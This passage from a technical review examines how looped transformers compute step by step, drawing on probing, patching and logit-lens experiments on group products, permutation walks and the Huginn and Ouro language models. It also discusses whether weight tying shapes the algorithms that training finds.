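Let $G$ be the map that one loop applies, so $h_{t+1} = G(h_t)$. Suppose the experimenter skips $k$ loops after loop $j$ and then runs the remaining $T - j - k$. The final state is

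$$G^{T-j-k}(h_j) = G^{T-j-k}\big(G^{j}(h_0)\big) = G^{T-k}(h_0) = h_{T-k}.$$

Skipping $k$ loops anywhere is therefore the same as stopping $k$ loops early. If the state reached a fixed point by loop $T-k$, then $h_{T-k} = h_T$ and the output doesn't change. If each of the last $k$ loops moves the state by at most $\varepsilon$, the skip changes the final state by at most $k\varepsilon$.

Suppose the block with a count runs for eight loops on the earlier walk with $H = 5$. Skipping one, two or three loops leaves the answer at node 1, while skipping four gives node 6. A block that recalls the answer from memory in its first loop also passes the tests with one, two and three skips. Those three tests show only that both blocks finished at least three loops before the end.

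The argument for similarity is that an attention pattern depends only on the state that enters the layer. The same holds for the loop's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of $h_{t+1}$ with respect to $h_t$) and for any features extracted from the state. If two loops start from the same state, all these quantities agree exactly, whatever happened in earlier loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove an approximate version for attention. When both loops use the same weights and the inputs are bounded, the change in a layer's attention pattern is at most a constant times the change in the layer's input.

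Zhang and colleagues found this limitation in practice. They trained 64 looped models on prefix parity or on adding one to a binary number. All 64 were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 models with enough solved inputs to test, skipping one loop never changed the answer to a solved input. Measures of similarity between loops were only weakly related to accuracy on longer inputs, with rank correlations between -0.32 and 0.32.

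As a replacement, they propose skipping several loops at every possible starting point, and report that some models tolerate such skips only after they have finished their main computation. This report conflicts with the identity above, which implies that the starting point of the skip can't matter in a loop that applies the same map every time. The contrast could instead arise in models whose block also receives the loop number, such as those of Sesodia and colleagues, because there $G$ changes from loop to loop.

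### The computation frontier

Zhang and colleagues applied convergence time and patching mainly to products in groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The input is a sequence $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and the target at each position $i$ is the product of the first $i$ elements. They used addition modulo 60 ($\mathbb{Z}_{60}$), the 24 permutations of four objects ($S_4$), the 60 even permutations of five objects ($A_5$) and all 120 permutations of five objects ($S_5$). The labels give the correct value of every intermediate result, and the loss scores the predictions at all positions after the last loop.

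On $S_4$ and $A_5$, every model that learned the task solved a prefix of the sequence that grew by a constant number of positions in each loop. The edge of this prefix is the computation frontier, and the number of positions it gains per loop is the frontier speed $v$. In a typical run on 32 elements with $v = 1$, the model solved the fifth position in the fifth loop and the last position in the last loop. In other runs, $v$ was close to 2 or 4, depending on how many loops training allowed. In theory, $S_4$ also allows an exact shortcut of fixed depth, and all four groups allow a parallel scan, but none of these models used either method.

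To check that the frontier is part of the computation and not just the readout, they replaced the state at one position after one loop and ran the remaining loops. In both models they tested, no position before the patched one changed in any of 72 combinations of position and loop. This part of the result is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention in these models must run in one direction, which prevents a patch from affecting earlier positions. The models have no position codes, so without a causal mask (which stops each position from attending to later ones), every position holding the same element would get the same output, and the models couldn't compute running products.

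Among the positions after the patched one, those the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while the patch corrupted the answers at those it had not yet reached. The boundary between the two groups moved at the same speed as the frontier in the decoded outputs. A model that solved every position early and only made the answers decodable later would not produce this pattern.

The same patches showed that models can store the results at solved positions in different ways. In an $A_5$ model, replacing the state at a solved position caused lasting damage at that position in only 2% of cases, because the model restored the right value within a loop. In two $S_4$ models and an $S_5$ model, the damage was permanent in 95 to 99% of cases. A patch that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the state, since the model may have repaired it.

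Frontier measurements at training lengths also predicted which runs would work on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 seeds on each of three tasks and recorded whether the frontier reached the end of a 32-element input within the loops allowed. The table compares this measure's rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs to that of a measure of similarity between successive states.

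| Measure at training lengths | $S_4$, few loops | $A_5$, one loop per element | Parity, one loop per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier completes 32 positions | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |

Similarity is informative only for $A_5$, where runs either learn the task or fail almost completely, and the failed ones settle early. The comparison is weakened by an inconsistency in the lengths reported for the longer inputs, which are 64 and 128 elements in the main text but 32 and 64 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, part of the predicted accuracy comes from a length used in training.

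### The staircase in permutation walks

The running products have a label for every position, but the permutation walk is scored only on its final node. Sesodia and colleagues therefore used the walk to test whether intermediate nodes appear without supervision. On the 16-node cycles described earlier, they probed the state after every layer at the position just before the answer.

For $H = 4$, the table gives the first layer at which each node along the walk became decodable. The looped model has a four-layer block and eight loops, so both architectures run 32 layers. The first three rows use the same random seed.

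| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate $10^{-3}$ | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate $10^{-3}$ (fails the task) | 27 | never | never | never |
| Untied, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, $10^{-3}$, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, roughly one node becomes decodable per loop after a slow start, which forms a staircase when plotted by layer and step. The untied model that solves the task has no decodable node beyond the start for 25 layers, and then all four appear within five layers. Two other seeds of this model behave similarly, except that in one the first node appears at layer 17. When training also scores the next token at three intermediate layers, the untied model forms a less regular staircase.

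The first 25 layers may still contribute before the late burst. The probes examine only a single position, so they would miss information prepared at the edge tokens or nodes held in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The probes do show that the untied model solves the task without making successive nodes linearly readable at the answer position the way the looped model does.

The staircase adapts to the loop count. On eight-step walks:

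- With 16 loops of a two-layer block, two of three seeds advanced about one node per loop and finished by loop 12. The remaining loops added no new nodes.
- With eight loops of a four-layer block, all three seeds followed roughly one node per loop. They needed about two loops for the first node and later made up the time by taking two steps in one loop.
- With four loops of an eight-layer block, the two seeds that answered at least 95% of these walks correctly took several steps within single loops.

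The logit lens also shows this advance. In one model with eight loops, the readout after loop $t$ predicted the node at step $t$, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at step 4 to 1.00 at step 7. It assigned a probability of at most 0.10 to nodes the walk had already passed, although probes could still decode them for about two more loops. This clear pattern appeared in only one seed for each loop count. In the others, the logit lens produced only the final answer, but the probes still found the intermediate nodes in most of these seeds.

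### Does the walk continue from the patched state?

Sesodia and colleagues then patched the states at the readout position and at the first digit of the answer. In the first test, the donor and receiver prompts had the same permutation but different start nodes. In two of three seeds, the model gave the donor's answer every time when they patched after the second loop or later, and in the third seed it did so from the sixth loop. An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the receiver's.

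This shows that the patched positions hold the information that determines the answer, but it doesn't identify that information. The patched run would output the donor's answer whether the state held the donor's current node and remaining count, its start node, or its final answer. A second test can separate these cases by using a donor with the same start node but a different permutation, while the receiver keeps its own edges.

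For example, let the start node be 2 and $H = 5$ on an eight-node cycle. The receiver's edges lead from each node $v$ to $v + 3 \pmod 8$, so its answer is 1. The donor's edges lead from $v$ to $v + 5 \pmod 8$, so it reaches node 4 after two steps and its answer is 3. Suppose the experimenter copies the donor's state into the receiver's run after the second step. If the copied state contains the current node and the later loops follow the receiver's edges for three more steps, the model goes $4 \to 7 \to 2 \to 5$ and answers 5. If the copied state already contains the donor's final answer, the model answers 3.

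The composed answer, 5 in this example, rose above chance in only one of five seeds with eight loops, where it reached 19%, and in no model with 16 loops. So the staircase is present and the patched positions matter, but this test gives little evidence that each loop looks up the current node's successor. Zhou and colleagues had much stronger evidence for Mealy machines, where a patched state led to the predicted continuation in every pair. The results may differ because the walk's states are tied to a particular permutation, or because the patched positions hold only part of what the model needs to continue.

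### Redirecting a frozen block

The observed trajectories also depend on the random seed. Besides the twelve eight-loop models described earlier, Wu and colleagues trained five models with six loops on walks of up to eight steps, scoring only the last output. On eight-step walks around ten-node cycles, three models advanced two nodes per loop for four loops and then stayed at the answer. The fourth advanced two nodes in some loops and one in others, and the fifth was irregular.

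Even a single trained block doesn't have one fixed step. Wu and colleagues took the fourth model, froze its weights and ran it for six loops on an eight-step query, so that it held the answer $u$. They then trained a linear map $J$ to change the state before one extra loop:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)).$$

The map $J$ acts on each token's vector separately, so it can't move information between tokens, which looking up an edge requires. If the output is the node after $u$, the frozen block must have looked up the edge. $J$ has 25,088 trainable parameters, and its training target was the correct node after the extra loop.

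On graphs that neither the block nor the map had seen in training, the extra loop gave the next node in 48.2% of cases without the map and 99.6% with it. Another map, trained to make the block advance two nodes, reached 98.2%. The same frozen weights thus performed one or two steps, depending on their input state.

This control works for only a few steps. Applying the one-step map twice gave the correct node in 93.6% of cases, but on new graphs a third application lowered accuracy to 56.3%. By the eighth, accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level for ten nodes. The map produces a state from which one more loop works, but later states soon drift out of the range it can handle.

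Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention. An attention head's output is $\alpha V$, the values $V$ weighted by the attention pattern $\alpha$. They ran the frozen block once with each map, then put the patterns from the two-step run into the one-step run, keeping the one-step run's own values. Averaged over three models, this raised two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse exchange raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The pattern therefore largely determines where the block looks next. Other parts of the state must account for the rest, since neither exchange reached the accuracy of the maps themselves.

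A map can't produce just any step. In five pairs of models that differed only in supervision, a one-step map worked in every case for models trained with labels at each loop, but a two-step map worked in only 13.2%. For models trained on final answers alone, the one-step map worked in 66.5% of cases and the two-step map in 50.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that $J$ selects among computations the block has already learned. If the map itself had performed the computation, the block's training would have mattered less.

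### Language models without a known sequence of steps

Ordinary text has no correct intermediate state for each loop, so researchers who study large looped language models have to guess what each step looks like or build a task in which they know the steps. Most of this work examines two models, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, arranged as two ordinary layers, a four-layer block that it loops, and two final layers. It was trained with a varying number of loops and scored only on the final output. Ouro loops its entire stack, which has 48 layers in the 2.6-billion-weight version, four times. It was scored on the output after every loop during training.

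Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They used arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as $2 \cdot 3 + 1$, and a prompt that made the model answer immediately. If Huginn computes 6 and then 7, the token "6" should rise in the ranking of possible outputs before the token "7". They tracked the tokens for the intermediate and final results over 16 loops on the 67 questions that Huginn got right and whose results were suitable single digits.

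Both tokens rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the order reversed for most questions, which Lu and colleagues say may be a sign of re-evaluation. They found little evidence of a step-by-step chain, but say their tools may have missed a subtler one. They compared the two digits with the word "the", but an unrelated digit would have been a better baseline because the logit lens ranked digits highly in most layers.

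The readings also depended on the layer and the decoder. At the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When Lu and colleagues passed the same state through Huginn's two final layers before decoding it, they got digits related to the problem. At the first layer the pattern reversed, and the logit lens gave digits while the final layers gave general words such as "answer". A tester who used only one decoder and one layer could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the loop depending on which ones they chose.

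### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that one kind of decoder can't recover one quantity at one layer and position. The model may hold that quantity at another position or in another form, so the failure doesn't prove that the model skips a step (see the second section). The failure is stronger evidence if the same decoder recovers a different quantity from the same layer and position, because that rules out a broken decoder.

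The 16-loop model of Sesodia and colleagues answers eight-step queries without decodable middle nodes. On four-step queries, its probe selectivity peaked at 0.80 for the first node, 0.33 and 0.30 for the next two, and 0.84 for the answer. The probes clearly work at that position, but the middle nodes are only partly readable. A node counts as undecodable if its selectivity is below 0.5, so it may still be partly represented. The logit lens at loop 13 also gave the second node, the third node and the answer a probability of 0.28 each. This model may hold several steps at once instead of moving cleanly from one to the next, or it may use a code that these tools only partly capture.

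Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the decoder explains part of Lu and colleagues' negative result. Lu and colleagues used no trained probes, and in the permutation walks, probes found intermediate nodes in most seeds where the logit lens did not. Differences in training may explain the rest. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, and its gradients passed through only the last eight. Each permutation model had a fixed number of loops, so its steps could adapt to that number.

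*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows that a decoder can miss content that is present in a model's states. The lens multiplies an early state by a fixed matrix, the average derivative of a later state with respect to the earlier one over 1,000 prompts, and then applies the model's readout. On Ouro, the lens produced punctuation throughout the first three loops when the later state came from the last loop, but it produced meaningful content from the second loop on when the later state came from the end of each loop.

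Wang and Reid traced one concept through the loops. The prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" requires the idea of Italy but doesn't mention it. Within one of Ouro's loops, the lens carried "Italy" to the end of the loop. It failed to do so between the second and third loops, although separate checks found the concept on both sides. Their explanation is that Ouro's training scores each loop's output, so each loop converts its results into something close to an output token, and the next loop encodes them again in a nonlinear way. A single linear map can't follow that conversion. In Huginn, the lens worked across about two loops before failing.

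Interventions can fail in the same way. In one of their experiments, removing a single direction from the state had no effect, which suggested that the model didn't use the concept. Removing ten directions did have an effect.

### Fixed points and repeated stages

Blayney and colleagues measured how the states move, leaving aside the question of steps. They ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on grade-school mathematics problems. In Huginn, a looped version of Llama and a model called Parcae, the state soon reached a fixed point. Once the state $X$ entering the block stops changing from loop to loop, the output of the first layer, $B_1(X)$, also stops changing, and so does the output of each later layer. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state repeats the same cycle in every loop. In the 1.4-billion-weight version of Ouro, the state kept drifting through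 all 128 loops.

In all four models, a given layer's attention patterns were very similar from loop to loop. For the three that converge, the bound on attention patterns implies this similarity, so it gives no information about what the early loops did. The bound doesn't guarantee it for Ouro, so the similarity over Ouro's first eight loops is a finding about the trained weights. In later loops, Ouro's attention behaviour diverged from its behaviour at the trained loop count.

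They also trained probes to choose the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose sharply for about ten loops and then levelled off, so the loops did improve the representation. In Ouro, logit-lens accuracy fell at the start of each later loop and recovered towards the end. This fits Wang and Reid's account, in which each loop first converts output-like states back into an internal form. Neither curve shows which algorithm the model runs, because a model that refines an approximate answer and one that takes discrete steps could both improve in this way.

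*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It reports that the contribution of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle in a language model that looped a four-layer block six times. But an untied model whose training had duplicated layers in its middle showed the same cycle. A periodic pattern is therefore a sign of repeated structure, and it does not show which steps, if any, the model repeats.

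### Giving Ouro a task with known steps

Wu and colleagues gave Ouro-2.6B a task with a correct state at every step. Each prompt describes how a letter passes from person to person, and the model must say who holds it after a given number of transfers. They lightly fine-tuned Ouro on prompts with one to four transfers, using four loops, and then froze it. Next, they trained a linear map on prompts with one to eight transfers. The map changes the model's state before the second, third and fourth loops.

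On 256 questions with eight transfers, Ouro answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. The effect again depended largely on attention. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads in the fourth loop from the run with the map into the run without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying the values instead, or patterns from the wrong loop or an unrelated prompt, gave no correct answers.

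A further test checked what these patterns do. In the first prompt, seven transfers bring the letter to person C, who hands it to D. In the second, C hands it to E, but the question is about a different chain, which ends with B. When the model ran on the second prompt with the attention pattern copied from the first, it answered E in 71.1% of cases. It had looked up C's entry, as in the first prompt, but read the name given in the second. When the heads' complete output was copied instead, the model answered D in 93.8% of cases.

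These tests found a look-up in Ouro, a large looped model, much like the one in the small graph models. But Ouro learned the task through fine-tuning, and the map was trained on questions of the same length as the test questions. The results show that Ouro's frozen block can follow a chain when the state entering it is right, but they do not show whether it does anything similar on ordinary text.

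## Whether sharing weights steers training towards step-by-step solutions

Trained looped transformers often complete one or a few steps of a task per loop. The shared weights may cause this, or a transformer of the same depth without shared weights might learn to do the same.

### The argument for a bias

Sesodia and colleagues state the common view that weight tying should favour learning a repeated function. It cannot do so by adding solutions, because an untied transformer can copy any looped one of the same width by giving all its blocks the same weights. Tying only removes solutions and changes how training moves among the rest. The argument that this favours a repeated step has three premises:

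- A step-by-step algorithm applies one function many times. A looped block stores that function once, while an untied model needs a copy in every block that uses it.
- A looped block collects gradient from every loop, so an example that improves a look-up in one loop improves it in all of them.
- A solution that needs a different computation at each depth is awkward for a shared block, which has to hold every computation at once and work out from its state which one is due.

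These premises favour a repeatable step, but the step need not be serial. Pointer doubling and Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity recursion also apply one function repeatedly. As with the hidden permutations, the premise about gradients helps only if the data include some examples short enough that learning a single step lowers the loss.

### What untied transformers learn on automata

Theorists understand the alternatives to a serial solution best for finite automata. An automaton has a set of states $Q$ and a rule $\delta$ that gives each new state from the old one and the next input symbol, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. Parity is a two-state automaton, and a running product in a group is an automaton whose state is the product so far. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked when a transformer with far fewer layers than input symbols can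 output an automaton's states exactly. They call such a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length $n$.

Every automaton has a solution that composes the effects of inputs instead of tracking the state, and its depth grows like $\log n$ for $n$ inputs. Suppose a walker stands on one of three squares, 0, 1 or 2, and the inputs "left" and "right" move it one square, or leave it in place at an edge. Write each input as a list of the squares it sends 0, 1 and 2 to, so "right" is $(1,2,2)$ and "left" is $(0,0,1)$. For the inputs right, left, left, right, the first round composes neighbouring pairs. Right then left gives $(0,1,1)$, and left then right gives $(1,1,2)$. The second round composes these two lists into $(1,1,1)$, so the walker ends on square 1 wherever it started. Four inputs take two rounds, and 100 inputs take seven.

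Some automata need even less depth. A single layer is enough for parity. Attention can average the bits up to a position, which gives the number of ones, and the feed-forward part can compute whether that number is odd or even. An automaton that moves round a ring with the inputs "advance" and "reverse" needs two such counts. One layer counts the reversals before each advance to find its direction, and another adds up the signed advances modulo the size of the ring.

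The Krohn–Rhodes theorem generalizes this idea by breaking every automaton of a type called solvable into modular counters and resettable memory cells, arranged so that each part reads the ones before it. Liu and colleagues use it to show that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the input length. The network may have to be extremely wide, however, because the bound on its feed-forward width is doubly exponential in the number of states. Automata that track products in $A_5$ or $S_5$ are not solvable, and no constant-depth transformer with polynomial width and logarithmic precision can simulate them unless the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal, which theorists doubt.

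The constant-depth solutions suit an untied transformer because each layer performs a different operation. Composing in pairs repeats the same operation in every round, so a looped block could also do it.

Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 untied layers on 19 automata. The inputs had 100 symbols, and the labels gave the correct state at every position. For each automaton, including those for $A_5$ and $S_5$, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs when the model had enough layers. Automata whose inputs don't commute needed more layers. Since 16 layers can't process 100 symbols at one symbol per layer, these models must have used a faster method.

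It is less clear which algorithms the trained networks used. On the walker task, some attention heads found the nearest edge, as in the hand-designed solution for that automaton. On parity, accuracy fell for inputs whose number of ones was rare in training, which suggests that the models counted ones and memorized which counts are odd. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks match their constructions, and they could interpret only a few simple models. For the group products, the accuracy figures are equally consistent with a tree of compositions and with a frontier that advanced more than six positions per layer.

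On parity, the transformers' shallow solutions failed on longer inputs and when the share of ones changed. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and applies the same weights to each, stayed perfect. It also learned $S_5$ when most of the training labels were missing, a condition under which transformers could fail. These results suggest that sharing a step helps, but the LSTM's design also forces it to work serially. A looped transformer sees all the symbols at once, so sharing weights doesn't force it to process them in any order.

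### The permutation walk at equal depth

Sesodia and colleagues compared looped and untied models directly. Both ran 32 layers in total and trained for 100,000 steps, starting with one-step walks and gradually moving to longer ones. For 16 nodes, the table counts the seeds that solved every walk of up to 15 steps. For 32 nodes, it gives the longest walk that each of three seeds solved without failing at any shorter length.

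| Setting | Four-layer block, eight loops | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, learning rate $10^{-3}$ | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, $10^{-3}$, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not run | 2 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6, 0 and 1 steps | 1, 1 and 1 step |

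The gap at $10^{-3}$ is unlikely to be luck. If both kinds of model were equally likely to succeed, five successes in ten runs would all come from the same kind once in 126 times. The difference at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ is a single seed, which is no evidence of an advantage, although the looped models solved the task sooner there, after 45,000 steps on average against 55,000. Looping therefore helps on this task mainly by widening the range of learning rates that work.

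The untied model trained at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ would probably still have failed with longer training, because its loss fell by less than 0.03 over the last 70,000 steps. The number of loops also mattered. At the same learning rate and total depth, a 16-layer block looped twice never solved the task, while blocks of eight, four and two layers, which looped more times, solved it in at least four of five seeds.

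On 32 nodes, where no walk of up to 15 steps has a shorter backward route, all three untied seeds learned a single look-up and never chained two. This fits the premise about storage, since an untied model needs another copy of the look-up in a later layer to take a second step. But only one of the three looped seeds did better than the untied ones. Having few parameters doesn't explain that seed's success, because an untied four-layer model of about the same size never got past one step in four seeds.

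The models differed in two ways besides tying. The looped model received a learned marker for the loop number, and the matrices that write the output of each attention and feed-forward part started at zero. Without the marker, three of four seeds still solved the task. Sesodia and colleagues didn't test the zero initialization separately. Zero initialization makes every layer pass its input through unchanged at the start of training, whereas each of the 32 untied layers added its own random contribution from the first step. Deep networks often tolerate high learning rates better when they start this way, so the initialization may account for some of the gap at $10^{-3}$.

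### A ladder from tied to untied

Zhang and colleagues varied the degree of weight tying in small steps. They fixed the total depth at 12 layers and cycled through $G$ sets of weights. With $G = 1$, a single layer runs 12 times. With $G = 2$, a two-layer block runs six times, and with $G = 12$, no layers share weights. The task was the running product. The table gives the average accuracy over all positions of 64-element inputs, twice the usual training length, for three seeds per setting.

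| Group and condition | $G=1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_4$, constant width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| $S_4$, matched parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| $A_5$, constant width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| $A_5$, matched parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At constant width, untying enlarges the model up to tenfold and helps slightly. With the number of parameters held fixed, the fully untied model is the worst on $S_4$, and on $A_5$ every model with three or more sets of weights scores 0.05. A model gets about that score by solving the first two products and guessing the other 62. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight reuse is necessary for learning the harder group and for extrapolating on the easier one. (They count nine failed seeds on $A_5$, although their table covers twelve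 such runs.)

The results support a weaker conclusion because neither comparison isolates the effect of tying. Matching parameters makes the untied model about 3.5 times narrower than the fully tied one, since the size of a weight matrix grows with the square of the width. A narrow model may struggle to represent 60 group elements and the $60 \times 60$ table of their products, whether or not its layers share weights. At constant width, the untied model beat the fully tied one on both groups, but it also had more parameters.

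Two sets of weights did best on both groups in the matched comparison, so full tying was not the best choice there either. Two sets may have done best because one layer of a two-layer block can prepare a look-up and the other can perform it, as in the hand-designed block for the permutation walk.

All the accuracies on $A_5$ are low. The fully tied model's 0.10 is equivalent to solving about five of the 64 products. It could also come from one of the three seeds learning a longer prefix while the others failed, which would match the all-or-nothing results that Zhang and colleagues report for this group elsewhere. The test is also hard for any serial solution. The fastest frontier Zhang and colleagues measured on $S_4$ advanced four positions per loop of a two-layer block, and at that speed 12 layers cover only 24 of the 64 positions.

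### Does tying replace a parallel scan?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that ordinary transformers learn parallel scans on running products, and that tying weights "flips" the choice to a serial frontier. They measured the part of this claim about looped models. These models formed a frontier even with learned position codes, which a scan could use to find the right partners.

They cite Liu and colleagues for the untied half. For their own untied models, they report only the accuracies in the ladder, not convergence times or frontier measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that a solution of logarithmic depth exists and find that training reaches high accuracy with few layers, but they don't identify a scan in their trained models for these groups.

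Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment on products of permutations gives better support for the untied half. Their fitted line implies that going from 12 to 24 layers multiplies the longest solvable prefix by about 5.7, whereas a frontier that moved a fixed number of positions per layer would only double it. The attention patterns that Sanford and colleagues found in untied models on a different task also resembled doubling. However, Merrill and Sabharwal fitted the accuracy of whole models, which doesn't show the order in which positions settle across layers. Their models also differed from those of Zhang and colleagues in more than tying. A direct test would track the layer at which each position settles in tied and untied models trained on the same inputs.

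### An explanation from the loss surface

If sharing weights makes training easier, the shape of the loss should show why. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (Gong, Liu and Teng, 2025) describes the loss surface as a river running through a valley. The river consists of directions in weight space with almost no curvature, and the valley consists of directions whose curvature exceeds a small threshold. A valley is U-shaped if its curvatures are all similar and well above the threshold, and V-shaped if they vary widely and some are close to the threshold. Gong and colleagues conjecture that an attention layer applied once produces a U-shaped valley and a looped one produces a V-shaped valley, and that movement inside a V-shaped valley pushes the weights further down the river.

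They analyse this push for a quadratic loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of curvatures in the valley, $\theta_0$ the initial offset of the valley weights from the valley floor, and $B$ the matrix that couples the valley to the river. As long as gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ converges in the valley, the total push over many steps is

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} B\,(I - \eta H)^k\, \theta_0 = B H^{-1} \theta_0,$$

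so a direction with curvature $\lambda$ contributes in proportion to $1/\lambda$. For random offsets, the average squared push grows with the sum of $1/\lambda^2$. In a U-shaped valley with curvatures 2 and 2, this sum is 0.5. In a V-shaped valley with curvatures 0.04 and 4, it is about 625.

Gong and colleagues' formula doesn't support their claim that the larger push comes from "hopping" between the steep walls of the valley. The total doesn't depend on the learning rate, which determines whether the weights hop or slide, and the steep direction adds almost nothing to it. A valley with two curvatures of 0.04 has no steep walls, yet its total would be 1,250, twice that of the V-shaped valley. Gong and colleagues say that training soon gets stuck in such a valley.

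The V shape is a conjecture based on measurements of a toy model. Gong and colleagues trained one attention layer without softmax, applied either once or three times, to predict the fourth symbol of short random sequences. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for the value matrix reached about 2.84 in the looped model and 0.83 in the single-pass model. After epoch 150, the looped model's accuracy on the least likely sequences rose from 44.65% to 54.72%. The single-pass model had stopped improving early in training.

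An untied three-layer model had a Hessian spectrum much like that of the single layer, so depth alone doesn't explain the looped model's spectrum. But the untied model was a control only for the Hessian measurements, and the accuracy comparison compares three passes with one. The task also has no chain of steps to learn, because the sequences come from a Markov process in which the fourth symbol depends only on the third.

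Gong and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models on parity, addition and three other algorithmic tasks. The looped models did better on longer inputs, but the models were matched in parameter count and not in depth. The looped models ran one loop per step of the training sequence and set their loop count at test time, so the result combines the effects of weight sharing, extra depth and a flexible stopping point.

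### Which solution, or how easily

The evidence that tying weights affects how easily training finds a solution is stronger than the evidence that it affects which solution training finds. Even the effect on ease doesn't appear in every task. The untied and looped models did about equally well on Saunshi and colleagues' addition task, and both kinds failed on Kim and Suzuki's hidden parity. Tying helped on the permutation walk when training began with single steps, so the block could learn a look-up and then reuse it.

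On that task, tying seems to have changed the pace of the algorithm more than the algorithm itself. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, where both kinds of model can solve the task, the nodes of a four-step walk appeared over layers 7 to 24 in the looped models, while in the untied ones they appeared in the late burst described earlier. The nodes appeared in the order of the walk in both kinds, except that in one case an untied model's answer appeared one layer before the node that precedes it in the walk. The untied models that solved the task thus also seem to walk step by step.

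Group products are the task where sharing weights is most likely to have changed the learned algorithm. Looped models work through the product serially, while untied models appear to handle lengths that grow exponentially with depth. The claim that sharing weights causes this difference is plausible but unproven, because no one has measured both kinds of model with the same method.

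## How the number of training loops shapes what is learned

Sharing weights seems to affect mainly how easily a model learns a step, while the number of loops in training affects how much work each loop does. On the permutation walk, Sesodia and colleagues' models took about one step per loop with 16 loops and several steps per loop with four. The number of training loops, $T_{\text{train}}$, which the experimenter sets before training, also influences whether the model keeps its answer when it runs for more loops than it was trained with.

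### Which loops the loss scores

A loop-count schedule is the rule that sets $T_{\text{train}}$ for each training input. Suppose the task is a running product over 32 elements with a label at every position, and the model solves it with a serial frontier. Five schedules then have these consequences:

| Schedule | Loops that the loss scores | Slowest frontier that gets every label right | A finished answer must last until |
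|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $T = 32$ for every length | 32 | 1 position per loop | Loop 32 |
| Proportional, $T = n$ | 32 | 1 | Loop 32 |
| Logarithmic, $T = \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 3$ | 8 | 4 | Loop 8 |
| Sampled from 16 to 48 | One loop in this range per batch | 2 | Loop 48 |
| Window over the last loops | 24 to 32 | 1.33 | Loop 32 |

The proportional schedule is the most permissive when only the final answer counts. On the permutation walk with $T = H$, for example, the hand-designed block satisfies it without a count. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) used this schedule, matching the loop count to the input length. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) object in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that this assumes the difficulty of each input is known in advance, which is rarely true outside algorithmic tasks.

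Training with a fixed loop count $T$ on walks of different lengths rules out a block that keeps no count, because it would overshoot on the shorter walks. A block could still wait before starting and reach the answer exactly at loop $T$.

Under the logarithmic schedule, a model that takes one step per loop runs out of loops on long inputs, but a parallel scan has enough because it needs only about five for 32 elements. However, the looped models that Zhang and colleagues trained this way on $S_4$ still learned to work through the sequence serially and left the ends of long sequences unsolved.

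A loss over several loops requires the model to reach the answer early and then keep it. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) introduced a window loss for in-context regression, which scores every loop from $b_0 = \max(b - w, 0)$ to $b$, where $b$ is the number of training loops and $w$ sets the window's width. The goal was a block that can run indefinitely, with every loop maintaining or improving the result. Regression suits this loss because each loop of gradient descent improves an approximate answer.

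*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) applies the loss to every loop, with either equal or geometrically decreasing weights. If the weights halve from loop to loop, the first loop gets about half of the total weight, so training strongly favors answering as early as possible.

### Frontier speed follows the loop budget

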